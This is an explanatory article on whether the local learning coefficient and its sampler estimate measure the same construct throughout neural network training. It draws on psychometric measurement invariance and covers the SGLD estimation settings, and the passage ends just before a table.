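# Do developmental interpretability metrics measure the same construct throughout training?

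## What do developmental interpretability metrics measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A random number, called the seed, determines their starting values. Training then changes the weights in many small steps that tend to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its data. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Runs that differ only in their seed are independent repeats of the same training.

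Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal machinery forms during training. Most interpretability research examines a finished network to work out which parts compute what. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the 2023 post that set out the agenda, proposed following the network through training instead. One of its motivating examples was the induction head, a small circuit in language models that forms rather suddenly and completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B at the next A. Some writers use the term more widely, for any study of how abilities come and go in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, discusses the finding that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt can appear and later fade. The narrower agenda rests on singular learning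 theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, and on one number from that theory, the local learning coefficient (LLC).

The motive for developing these metrics is safety. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that behavioural testing cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. If harmful structure forms in identifiable steps, however, developers might detect it by tracking the right metric during training. The hope in the founding post was to detect when a structural change happens and trace it to a subset of the weights. Ideally, developers could then intervene or abort the run.

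The same post listed ways the premise behind that hope could be false. Perhaps only a few large structures form abruptly, while almost everything else accumulates gradually with no marker to look for. Or abrupt changes might happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no way to sort the important ones from the rest. The work has still attracted money. Timaeus, the research group behind much of it, has merged with Resolution, a new organisation that raised $160 million in its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

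### Volume near a minimum

The LLC describes the surroundings of a local minimum, a setting of the weights w\* that no nearby setting improves on. Draw a small ball around w\*, pick a tolerance ε, and collect all the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by less than ε. Call the volume of this collection V(ε). As the tolerance goes to zero the volume shrinks too, and the LLC is the exponent of the shrinkage. In the definition of Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*,

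V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Often m is 1 and the logarithm drops out, but it stays for a loss like w₁²w₂², where λ is 1/2 and m is 2. When λ is low, many almost equally good weights remain even at a strict tolerance. Such a minimum is highly degenerate, meaning that the weights can move in many ways while the loss hardly changes.

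*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a few cases that can be worked by hand. Suppose first that there are three weights and the loss near the minimum is a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + a₃w₃², with positive coefficients. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/a₁), √(ε/a₂) and √(ε/a₃). Its volume is (4π/3) · ε^(3/2) / √(a₁a₂a₃), so λ = 3/2, with each quadratic direction contributing one half.

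If the loss no longer depends on the third weight, the ellipsoid becomes a cylinder. Its cross-sectional area shrinks in proportion to ε, but its length does not depend on ε, so λ falls to 1. An unused direction therefore lowers λ by one half. A direction can also be degenerate and still affect the loss. With a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the half-width is about ε^(1/2) in the first direction and about ε^(1/4) in each of the others. Each quartic direction therefore adds one quarter to λ, and the total is again 1.

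| Loss near the minimum | Volume shrinks like | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + a₃w₃² | ε^(3/2) | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | ε | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | ε | 1 |

The coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ affect the ellipsoid's volume but not the exponent. If a₁ were a hundred times larger, the valley would be ten times narrower in that direction and the volume ten times smaller at every tolerance, but the volume would still shrink at the same rate as the tolerance decreased. The Hessian trace, the sum of the second derivatives and a standard measure of curvature, would increase, while the LLC would stay at 3/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against thinking of the LLC as the broadness of a basin. However, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post that accompanied an earlier version of their paper, describes the LLC as "basin broadness".

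The LLC's independence from curvature is a special case of its invariance under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove this invariance by showing that such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which does not affect the exponent. In many real networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the function. Curvature measures change under this rescaling, which is a serious weakness, but the LLC does not. However, the proof requires the limit ε → 0, and Lau and colleagues point out that the volume at any fixed tolerance is not invariant.

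The last two rows of the table also show that equal LLCs do not imply the same geometry, let alone the same mechanism. The LLC is 1 for both losses, but one has a weight with no effect and the other has two weights with weak effects.

### The free-energy formula

The case for calling λ a complexity comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior, a spread of probability over all settings, and after n examples it holds a posterior, in which the probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ is the average loss on those examples. To find how much probability a whole neighbourhood of w\* has, one integrates this expression over the neighbourhood. Minus the logarithm of the result is the local free energy Fₙ, so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula gives its behaviour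 for large n:

Fₙ ≈ n · ℓₙ(w\*) + λ · log n,

with a remainder that grows no faster than log log n.

The λ log n term comes from the volume of parameter settings that remain plausible after n examples. These are roughly the settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. In a classical statistical model with d parameters and no degeneracy, λ equals d/2, and the term is the usual penalty for the number of parameters. Neural networks are degenerate, so λ takes the place of d/2 in the formula.

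With two minima, the formula describes a trade-off between loss and λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a simple but misaligned solution with higher loss and a complex, aligned solution with higher λ. The simple solution has more posterior probability as long as n / log n is smaller than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. In a hypothetical case where the losses differ by 0.01 and the λ values by 10, this threshold is 1,000, which n / log n reaches at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, the posterior concentrates on the misaligned solution, even though it would favor the aligned one in the limit of infinite data.

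So λ measures a solution's complexity as the penalty, per unit of log n, that it receives in Bayesian inference for needing its weights set precisely. Lau and colleagues also describe λ in terms of information. When m is 1, it is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports Watanabe's proof that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where λ is now the global coefficient, the lowest LLC among the best solutions. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same idea when it describes the LLC as determining which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours.

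This is complexity relative to a particular model, however, and it can differ from complexity in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues show this with a toy model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model is almost purely the lookup table, and w can change considerably before the output changes noticeably. The LLC there is 1/16. At w = 1 the model computes the identity function, small changes in w affect the output immediately, and the LLC is 1/2. By this measure, the random table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the LLC may be less arbitrary in real networks, but they leave the question open. The LLC also depends on the data distribution, so the same weights can have a different LLC on different data.

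### From Bayesian inference to training

As a Bayesian learner sees more examples, the loss term of the free energy grows faster than the λ term, and most of the posterior can jump from a simple region to a more complex and more accurate one. If ordinary training passes through a similar sequence, then loss and λ are the natural quantities to track, and λ might change while the loss curve looks smooth. Hoogland and colleagues followed this reasoning when they estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints of two small transformers and used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into stages.

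It is far from certain that the theory of Bayesian learning applies to gradient training. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient training moves a single set of weights toward lower loss as the number of steps grows. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges that individual particles do not undergo phase transitions in physics, and that a training run is more like a particle than a gas. It still conjectures a link between the two processes because the shape of the loss governs both. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the post, counted the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and gradient descent as one of two missing pieces in the theory. Hoogland and colleagues call the relation "an analogy".

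There is some evidence that the analogy holds in small systems. In 2023 work cited by Hoogland and colleagues, tiny autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, made rapid transitions between encoding schemes under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with matching jumps in the estimated LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a transformer that first approached a general solution to a family of regression problems, with a lower estimated LLC, and later converged on a memorising solution with a higher one. The free-energy formula predicts this order. Neither result shows that gradient descent finds the weights the posterior would favour, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that it need not. The approach has since become a working convention. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical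 Data*, treat the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model" and study the network through it. That gives the measurements a precise meaning at each checkpoint, but it does not explain why training moved from one checkpoint to the next.

### Construct, defined quantity and estimate

This literature uses "complexity" for three different things. The first is the construct, the property that safety researchers care about and that a measurement is meant to capture. Here it is something like the amount of internal structure in a network, or the complexity of the algorithm it runs. The second is the local learning coefficient (LLC), an exponent with an exact meaning at a local minimum. The third is the LLC estimate, the number shown in published plots. It comes from a sampling procedure that randomly perturbs the weights around a checkpoint and records how much the loss rises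 on average.

The LLC is at best an indirect measure of the construct, because its value depends on the model and data, different geometries can have the same value, and its theory uses Bayesian inference as a stand-in for training. Whether a rise in the LLC accompanies new mechanisms in the network is an empirical question that researchers have to answer by examining the mechanisms themselves.

The LLC also differs from its estimate for more technical reasons. The LLC is defined at local minima, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* acknowledges "a slight sleight of hand" on this point. The LLC is also a limit, whereas a sampler always explores a region of finite size. Researchers can't correct for these differences in modern language models, because the exact values aren't known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning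 Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the families with known exact values, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, and notes that the usual sampler has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. For three-layer networks with a broad class of activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound rather than an exact value, after an earlier bound proved far from known values in some cases.

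In a network of 3 million weights, a minimum without any degeneracy would have an LLC of 1.5 million. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model of about that size, and its estimated LLC rose by a net of about 58 over the whole of training. Real degeneracy may account for most of the difference, but the sampler's settings can also lower the estimate, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributes. If the estimate rises by 20 between two checkpoints, the network may have built something new, or the geometry may have changed without a corresponding change in what the network computes. The second checkpoint may also just lie on a steeper part of the landscape, where the same perturbations from the sampler raise the loss more.

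Researchers want to make three kinds of comparison with these metrics, and each has different requirements. Comparing checkpoints within one run is the most favourable case, because the architecture stays fixed and the data and sampler settings can too. But the checkpoints differ in how far training has progressed, and therefore in how far the model is from even an approximate minimum. Psychometricians face the same difficulty when they give one test to children of different ages. They ask for measurement invariance, meaning that children with the same amount of the measured property should have the same distribution of scores at every age.

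Comparing λ between architectures is harder because λ is defined relative to a model, and each architecture is a different model. Lau and colleagues thought it most useful to compare relative values between networks with shared context, such as those that differ only in batch size or learning rate.

Larger networks have more directions that could contribute to the LLC, and they may need different sampler settings from small ones. Safety work would depend heavily on comparing LLCs across scales. A team that learned from small networks what a dangerous rise in the LLC looks like, and then watched for the same rise in a frontier model, would be assuming that a change of 20 means the same thing in both.

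## What would it take for a metric to measure the same thing at two times?

Equal rises in an LLC estimate early and late in training reflect equal gains in structure only if a one-unit increase represents the same amount of structure in both periods. Psychologists require measurement invariance for such comparisons, and they have worked out how much of it each comparison needs.

### Meredith's definition

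Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated the definition that later work generally builds on. Let X be the score, W the construct, and V whatever distinguishes the groups or occasions, such as sex or age. The score is measurement invariant with respect to V if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v,

where F is the probability that the score is x or lower. For someone who already knows how much of the construct a person has, learning the person's group adds nothing to the prediction of the score.

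The definition allows groups to have different scores. Twelve-year-olds will do better than eight-year-olds on an invariant vocabulary test because they know more words. Equal scores don't show invariance either, since a real difference and a measurement difference can cancel out. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) stresses that invariance makes scores comparable, whether or not they are equal.

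Meredith's example used twelve cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. His model of the underlying abilities fitted satisfactorily only when he let some tests differ between the sexes in ways those abilities did not explain. On a test of general information, he attributed the remaining difference to the men's better education. Anyone who used that test alone to compare abilities would have mistaken some of the effect of education for a difference in ability.

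Meredith also warned that invariance does not carry over to finer divisions. A test may be invariant between men and women but not once the researcher splits each sex by age. Likewise, a training metric that behaves the same way in runs with different seeds may still behave differently at different stages of each run.

### The factor model and four levels of invariance

To make the definition testable, psychometricians usually assume that the score depends on the construct along a straight line:

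score = a + b × C + e.

Here C is the amount of the construct. The intercept a is the expected score when C is zero, the loading b is the number of points each unit of C adds to the score, and e is random error with an average of zero. Each indicator has its own intercept, loading and error variance.

Now let the average amount of the construct be C₁ on one occasion and C₂ on a later one. The errors average out, so the mean score changes by

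(a₂ − a₁) + b₂C₂ − b₁C₁.

If the same indicators reflect the same construct on both occasions, they have configural invariance. A change in score is still ambiguous, because the intercept, the loading and the construct could each have caused it. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which reduces the change to (a₂ − a₁) + b(C₂ − C₁). The unit is now the same, but the zero point may have moved. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, so the change is b(C₂ − C₁) and depends only on the construct. Strict invariance adds equal error variances. If the errors are normally distributed, the whole distribution of scores at a given C is then the same on both occasions, as Meredith's definition requires.

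Leitgöb and colleagues explain which comparisons between groups each of these levels allows. Metric invariance is enough to compare covariances, because a score's covariance with an outside variable is b times the construct's covariance with that variable and doesn't depend on the intercept.

| Level | What stays the same | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect the construct | Nothing yet |
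| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also averages of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as for scalar |

Researchers fit the least restricted model first, then add the constraints one level at a time. They accept each level if it hardly worsens the fit.

### A score that rises while the construct falls

Without metric invariance, a score can rise while the construct falls. For example, if the intercept is 10, the loading 2 and the construct 5, the expected score is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. If the loading later doubles to 4 and the construct falls to 3, the expected score rises to 10 + 4 × 3 = 22. An observer who assumed the loading was still 2 would conclude that the construct had risen to 6, and an alarm set at a score of 21 would go off even though the construct had fallen by 40 percent.

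A shift in the intercept can have the same effect. If the loading stays at 2 and the intercept rises from 10 to 16, a construct of 3 again gives 22. Infinitely many combinations of intercept, loading and construct fit the same two scores. Repeating the measurement does not help, because averaging reduces only random error and would still give 20 the first time and 22 the second.

A second indicator can help. Suppose it has an intercept of 0 and a stable loading of 3, so that it falls from 15 to 9 while the first score rises from 20 to 22. Because the two scores move in opposite directions, at least one has changed its relation to the construct, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

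Two indicators can agree even when their loadings have changed. Both scores would rise to 30 if the loadings doubled while the construct stayed at 5, or if the loadings stayed the same while the construct doubled to 10. Comparing several indicators can therefore reveal drift that affects them unevenly, but not drift that they share. Many training metrics come from the same loss landscape, so they may drift together.

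### What each use of a metric requires

An alarm set at a fixed threshold requires scalar invariance. If a team treats an estimate above the threshold as a reason to stop, the threshold has to correspond to the same amount of the construct at every checkpoint where the team applies it. A change in either the loading or the intercept would break that correspondence.

Strictly, the alarm also needs equal error variances. Meredith made this point about selecting employees or students, where equally qualified applicants have different chances of passing the cut-off if scores are noisier in one group. Suppose the alarm is set at 20 and the expected score is 18. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, about 2 percent of measurements will set it off. With a standard deviation of 2, about 16 percent will. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the test of strict invariance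 because it has no direct consequences for comparing averages. But a team watching one expensive training run has to act on individual measurements, so noise matters more to it.

Comparisons of amounts of change can be valid even when intercepts differ. If an estimate rises from 30 to 50 in one run and from 110 to 130 in another, and the runs share a loading b but have different intercepts, their levels are not comparable. But both runs gained 20/b units of the construct, provided neither run's intercept moved during the rise, because subtraction removes an intercept only if it is the same at the start and the end. Under that condition, metric invariance between the runs is sufficient. The same applies when comparing an early rise with a late one in a single run, where the intercept may shift between the two periods but not within either.

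Even with perfect invariance, claims about ratios, such as that a network became twice as complex, also require knowing the zero point. If a score rises from 20 to 30, the construct has doubled if the intercept is 10, but grown by half if the intercept is 0.

Finding a turning point requires only a stable increasing relation between the construct and the metric. *Valid Measurement Without Factorial Invariance* (Edwards and Wirth, 2010) quotes Lord and Novick's classic textbook, in which an observable variable counts as a measure of a construct if its expected value increases with the construct. If the expected score is f(C), where f is increasing and does not change over time, the expected score rises when the construct C rises and levels off when C levels off. The function f can be curved, unknown and different in every run. This is much weaker than requiring a shared linear relation, and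 researchers rely on it when they divide training into stages at the plateaus of an LLC curve.

The relation between the score and the construct does have to stay fixed around the turning point. Suppose the construct follows 5 − (t − 10)²/10, where t counts thousands of training steps, so that it peaks at step 10,000. With a loading of 2 and a fixed intercept, the score also peaks then. If the intercept instead rises by 0.4 per thousand steps, the slope of the score is 0.4 − 0.4(t − 10), which reaches zero at t = 11, so the score peaks a thousand steps late. A flatter peak would make the delay longer, because the construct would take longer to fall fast enough to offset the same drift.

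### Kinds of change over time

Developmental psychologists face these problems when they follow the same people for years. Widaman, Ferrer and Conger observed in 2010 that researchers traditionally use one score per person on each occasion and assume that it reflects the same construct each time. Researchers can test this assumption if they have several indicators. If the constraints hold, the scores are on the same metric and support stronger conclusions. An LLC curve is like the traditional approach because it has only one number per checkpoint.

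In clinical psychology, Moriarity, Mac Giollabhui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the ASEBA Youth/Adult Self-Reports* that without invariance, part of an observed difference between two times may come from changes in the measure's own properties. A course of mindfulness therapy, for example, may change what people understand by mindfulness, and so how they answer questions about their own. *Examining the Factor Structure of the 39-Item and 15-Item Versions* therefore applied the steps of Widaman and colleagues to a questionnaire that patients filled in before and after such a course.

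In 1976 the organisational researcher Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues named three kinds of change that a before-and-after comparison can mix together. Alpha change is a real change in the amount of the construct, measured on a fixed scale. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale. A manager might rate her own listening 4 out of 5, learn at a workshop what good listening involves, and then rate herself 3 without having got any worse. Gamma change is a change in the concept itself. If she took "leadership" to mean giving clear orders before the workshop and helping others decide afterwards, her two leadership ratings describe different things.

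In the factor model, alpha change is a change in C, beta change is a change in the intercept or the loading, and gamma change is roughly a failure of configural invariance. Although a network does not rate itself, all three have counterparts in training. The network may have more structure (alpha), each piece of structure may add more to the estimate (beta), or the estimate may have begun to depend on something else, such as the steepness of the loss landscape (gamma). Leitgöb and colleagues describe a statistical method for separating true change from shifts in measurement in longitudinal surveys, but it requires several indicators at each time point.

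The signs of a construct can change with age even when the construct does not, which psychologists call heterotypic continuity. Biting, for example, is a sign of externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, but mainly in young children. *Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity* describes two common ways of handling this, both of which keep the items identical across ages. Some researchers drop every item that does not apply at all ages. One study of conduct problems from age 7 to 26 therefore left out running away and staying out late, and so lost some of the signs most typical of adolescence. Other researchers ask all the questions at all ages, but identical questions can measure different things at different ages. Disobeying authority is a symptom in a small child but may be a protest against injustice in an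 older person.

Different questions can also measure the same thing. Edwards and Wirth simulated a study of delinquency at ages 8, 12 and 16, with four questionnaires for successive age ranges. Each age group answered two, and neighbouring age groups had one in common. The true averages were 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Simple mean scores were 1.99, 2.17 and 2.19, which made it look as if delinquency had almost stopped rising after 12. A model that linked the ages through the shared questionnaires estimated the averages as −0.04, 0.24 and 0.57, close to the true values.

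Edwards and Wirth go further and treat some failures of invariance, which they call "constructive non-invariance", as evidence for a measure. A good theory of delinquency should predict that defying one's parents is less informative at 12 than at 8, and that hitting is more informative at 16 than at 12. If the predicted shifts appear, they support the claim that the items measure delinquency. This works only if researchers make the predictions in advance, since almost any shift can be explained afterwards.

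Using the same sampler settings at every checkpoint does not guarantee that a metric measures the same thing throughout training, just as repeating the same questions does not guarantee it for a questionnaire. Adjusting the settings as training proceeds is not enough by itself either. Edwards and Wirth could compare different questionnaires only because some of the questions overlapped.

Development can also mean replacing one method with another. *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development* considers people who move through qualitatively different strategies. It assumes that the strategies can be ordered from less to more advanced and that each person uses one at a time. A single scale makes sense under those assumptions, but the order has to come from a theory of the task. A network that replaces a general solution with a memorising one might likewise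 become more complex in the Bayesian sense without gaining more of what it had before.

### Is full invariance necessary?

Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, take the standard view that researchers should test a measure for invariance before comparing averages across groups or occasions. Without invariance, the construct may have a different structure or meaning in each group or on each occasion, so researchers cannot meaningfully compare it. But about a third of the invariance tests in their literature review reported only partial invariance, in which some indicators pass and others do not.

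Leitgöb and colleagues acknowledge that exact invariance of every item is rare in survey data, and they describe several ways to relax the requirement. Some researchers accept a comparison if at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Others let all the parameters differ slightly, assuming the differences are too small to matter.

Whether a shift is small enough to ignore depends on the claim. Suppose the loading is 2 and the intercept may have shifted by up to 2 points in either direction. A 20-point rise in the score then means the construct grew by 9 to 11 units, but a 2-point rise could mean it grew by anywhere from 0 to 2 units.

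In *Non-Invariance*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) object to the orthodoxy. They argue that much non-invariance in international surveys comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. If half of a country's respondents answer yes to a yes/no question, the variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95 percent answer yes, the variance is less than 0.05. Answers that vary so little can't covary much with the answers to other questions, so the loadings change even if everyone understands the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance did not affect how their survey measures related to other variables.

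Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are wrong both conceptually and statistically. One disagreement is over how the items relate to the construct. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers, as a fever causes a high thermometer reading. In a formative measure, the items make up the construct, as income and education make up an index of social status. The items of a formative measure need not vary together in the same way everywhere, so the usual tests are much less informative. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative without enough theoretical support. Welzel and two of his co-authors restated their case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), challenging the "unquestioned authority" of invariance tests.

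In *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement on more general grounds. They argue that when invariance fails, researchers can define the comparison in more than one way, and that nothing favours the partial-invariance approach over the others. In the example with two indicators, a researcher who trusts the first would conclude that the construct grew from 5 to 6, while one who trusts the second would conclude that it shrank from 5 to 3.

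Some comparisons remain usable in practice. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* examined trust in data from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey. At the country level, simple composite scores were practically indistinguishable from scores based on approximate invariance.

The critics are right that a score can be useful even if it fails a test of exact invariance. A training metric could be a good warning sign even if its loading on the construct drifts, as long as it predicts the dangerous event. But the prediction has to hold at the stage and scale where the team uses it, and a prediction learned on early checkpoints or small models gives no assurance of that. Comparing scores can still mislead when invariance fails for a purely arithmetical reason. If a scale is compressed near its end, for example, equal gains in the score represent unequal gains in the construct.

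### Invariance in AI evaluation

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Meredith's definition to argue against giving language models tests designed for people. In a personality questionnaire, for example, agreeing that one is talkative raises the extraversion score and agreeing that one is quiet lowers it. A model that gives the same answer to every item therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where human averages often lie too. Its total looks human, although its answers don't reflect any such trait. Sühr and colleagues conclude that if invariance between people and models fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between them.

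They raise the same issue for comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Averaging over all questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though there is no prior reason to think law is a better indicator of general intelligence.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on dilemmas designed to measure cultural values, varying the role, the topic, the language and the randomness of the answers. The ranking of the models remained stable even when their absolute scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. One could use such a benchmark to say which model leans further in some direction, but a fixed pass mark would mean different things under different conditions.

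*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a broader programme that would profile AI agents on several traits and monitor them for drift over time. These projects all concern how models respond to questions. Before using the framework on a number computed from the weights during training, one has to ask whether it applies at all.

### Can a mathematical quantity fail to be invariant?

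Psychometrics studies things like intelligence and delinquency, which have no exact definition and can't be observed directly. The LLC, by contrast, has an exact mathematical definition that applies in the same way at every local minimum. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the LLC measures the same thing early and late in training, only how far the estimates are from the true values, which is a question for numerical analysis.

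This is correct as long as researchers draw conclusions only about the exponent. Body mass index also has an exact formula, weight divided by the square of height, and with good scales the error is negligible. But the same value corresponds to different amounts of body fat at different ages, so doctors judge children's values against charts for their age. Researchers who take a rise in the LLC as a sign of new internal structure are using it the way doctors use body mass index, as an indirect measure of something else.

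Defining complexity as the LLC would guarantee that the LLC measures the same thing throughout training, but this definition would not support any inference about mechanisms or dangerous behaviour.

The framework also covers estimation error. Let C in the factor model be the true LLC and the score be its estimate. If the sampler underestimates by a constant amount, the intercept is too low, but comparisons between checkpoints are still valid. If it recovers half of the true value early in training and nearly all of it later, the loading has changed, and the estimate can rise while the LLC stays the same. Error that varies with the stage of training is therefore a failure of invariance. Researchers can check for it directly in the few families of models where they know the exact LLC.

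The objection does not hold between minima, because the LLC has no defined value there for an estimate to deviate from. One can instead define the target as the value the estimator would return at its chosen settings with unlimited sampling. This finite-scale quantity has an exact value at every checkpoint, so estimation error is well defined again. But it differs from the LLC, and its relation to the LLC and to the network's internal structure can change as the weights change.

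## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and which choices change the number?

The sampling procedure used to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) has half a dozen adjustable settings. Some hardly affect the estimate, but others can change it by a factor of ten or more for the same network.

### From free energy to average loss

One way to estimate λ from the free-energy formula is to compute the local free energy, subtract n · ℓₙ(w\*), and divide by log n. Lau and colleagues call this the idealised estimator. It is impractical for a large network because the free energy is an integral over every setting of the weights near w\*.

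They begin by replacing the sharp boundary of the neighbourhood with a penalty that grows with distance from the checkpoint. The result is a probability distribution, the localised posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²).

Here ‖w − w\*‖ is the distance between w and the checkpoint w\*. A larger inverse temperature nβ concentrates the distribution on weights with lower loss, and a larger localisation strength γ concentrates it on weights nearer the checkpoint.

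Next they avoid computing the free energy at all. Watanabe had shown that if β is 1/log n, then n times the average loss under the posterior agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. Putting this average into the idealised estimator gives

λ̂ = nβ · (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w\*)),

where E is the average over the localised posterior.

The volume law explains why the factor nβ appears. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is proportional to ε^λ. If we ignore γ, the posterior density of the excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβ · ε). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

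To approximate the average, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps. It starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ · ∇ℓₘ(w) + γ · (w\* − w)] + √η · ξ.

The gradient ∇ℓₘ comes from a small random batch of m examples, η is the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. A sequence of these steps is called a chain. Researchers average the loss along one or more chains, often after discarding an initial stretch called the burn-in. They then subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

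The theory behind this has an unproven step, even before any sampling. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss matches the free energy of the soft-boundary version. They conjecture that this version has the same λ as the original under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

### A soft count of stiff directions

A single direction in weight space is enough to show what the estimator returns at fixed settings. Suppose that moving a distance x from the checkpoint along this direction raises the loss by ax²/2, where a is the curvature. Under the localised posterior, x then has a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβ · a + γ). The average rise in loss is a/2 times that variance, so the direction contributes

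½ · nβ · a / (nβ · a + γ)

to the estimate. This formula follows directly from the posterior above, on the assumption that the sampling is perfect.

Every quadratic direction with positive curvature adds one half to the true LLC, however small the curvature. A direction with curvature a adds close to one half to the estimate only if nβ · a is much larger than γ. If a equals γ/nβ, it adds one quarter. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of 21.7 and a γ of 100 for their two-layer language model, so a direction adds one quarter to their estimate when its curvature is about 4.6.

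| Curvature | Contribution to the LLC | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 46 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions that are stiffer than the cut-off. (Hoogland and colleagues' printed update rule has γ/2 where their posterior implies γ. If their code follows the printed rule, the cut-off is about 2.3.)

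Changes in curvature can alter this count without changing the LLC. Suppose 1,000 directions have a curvature of 0.46 at one checkpoint and 4.6 at a later one. The LLC is 500 both times, but the estimate rises from about 45 to 250. In the factor model, the loading has increased, because each direction now adds more to the score. Conversely, if a direction with a curvature of 0.01 becomes completely flat, the LLC falls by 0.5, but the estimate falls by only about 0.001.

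The estimate leaves out even more of the contribution from directions that are degenerate but still in use. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ adds 0.25 to the LLC. At γ = 100, the sampler typically moves only about 0.1 along it, where x⁴ is tiny, so the direction adds about 0.006 to the estimate.

If nearly all curvatures are far below the cut-off, each direction contributes about nβ · a/(2γ), and the estimate becomes a fixed multiple of the Hessian trace. A strongly localised estimate therefore loses the LLC's main advantage over the Hessian trace, which is its independence from curvature. In their troubleshooting advice, Lau and colleagues similarly warn that if γ is too large, the pull toward the checkpoint outweighs the gradient and the sampler loses its sensitivity to the local geometry.

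The formula is only a guide, because real loss landscapes are not sums of independent quadratic directions. But the size of the perturbations confirms that the language-model estimates are far from the limit that defines the LLC, which describes weights whose loss is almost as low as the checkpoint's. Dividing an estimate by nβ recovers the average rise in loss. The model's estimate increased by a net of about 58 over training, so the sampler raised the loss by 2.7 nats (the unit of this loss) more at the end than at the start. All of training lowered the test loss by only about 4.5 nats.

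Researchers have chosen very different cut-offs. The table compares two models from Hoogland and colleagues with the smallest deep linear network from Lau and colleagues, who used these simple networks to check the estimator.

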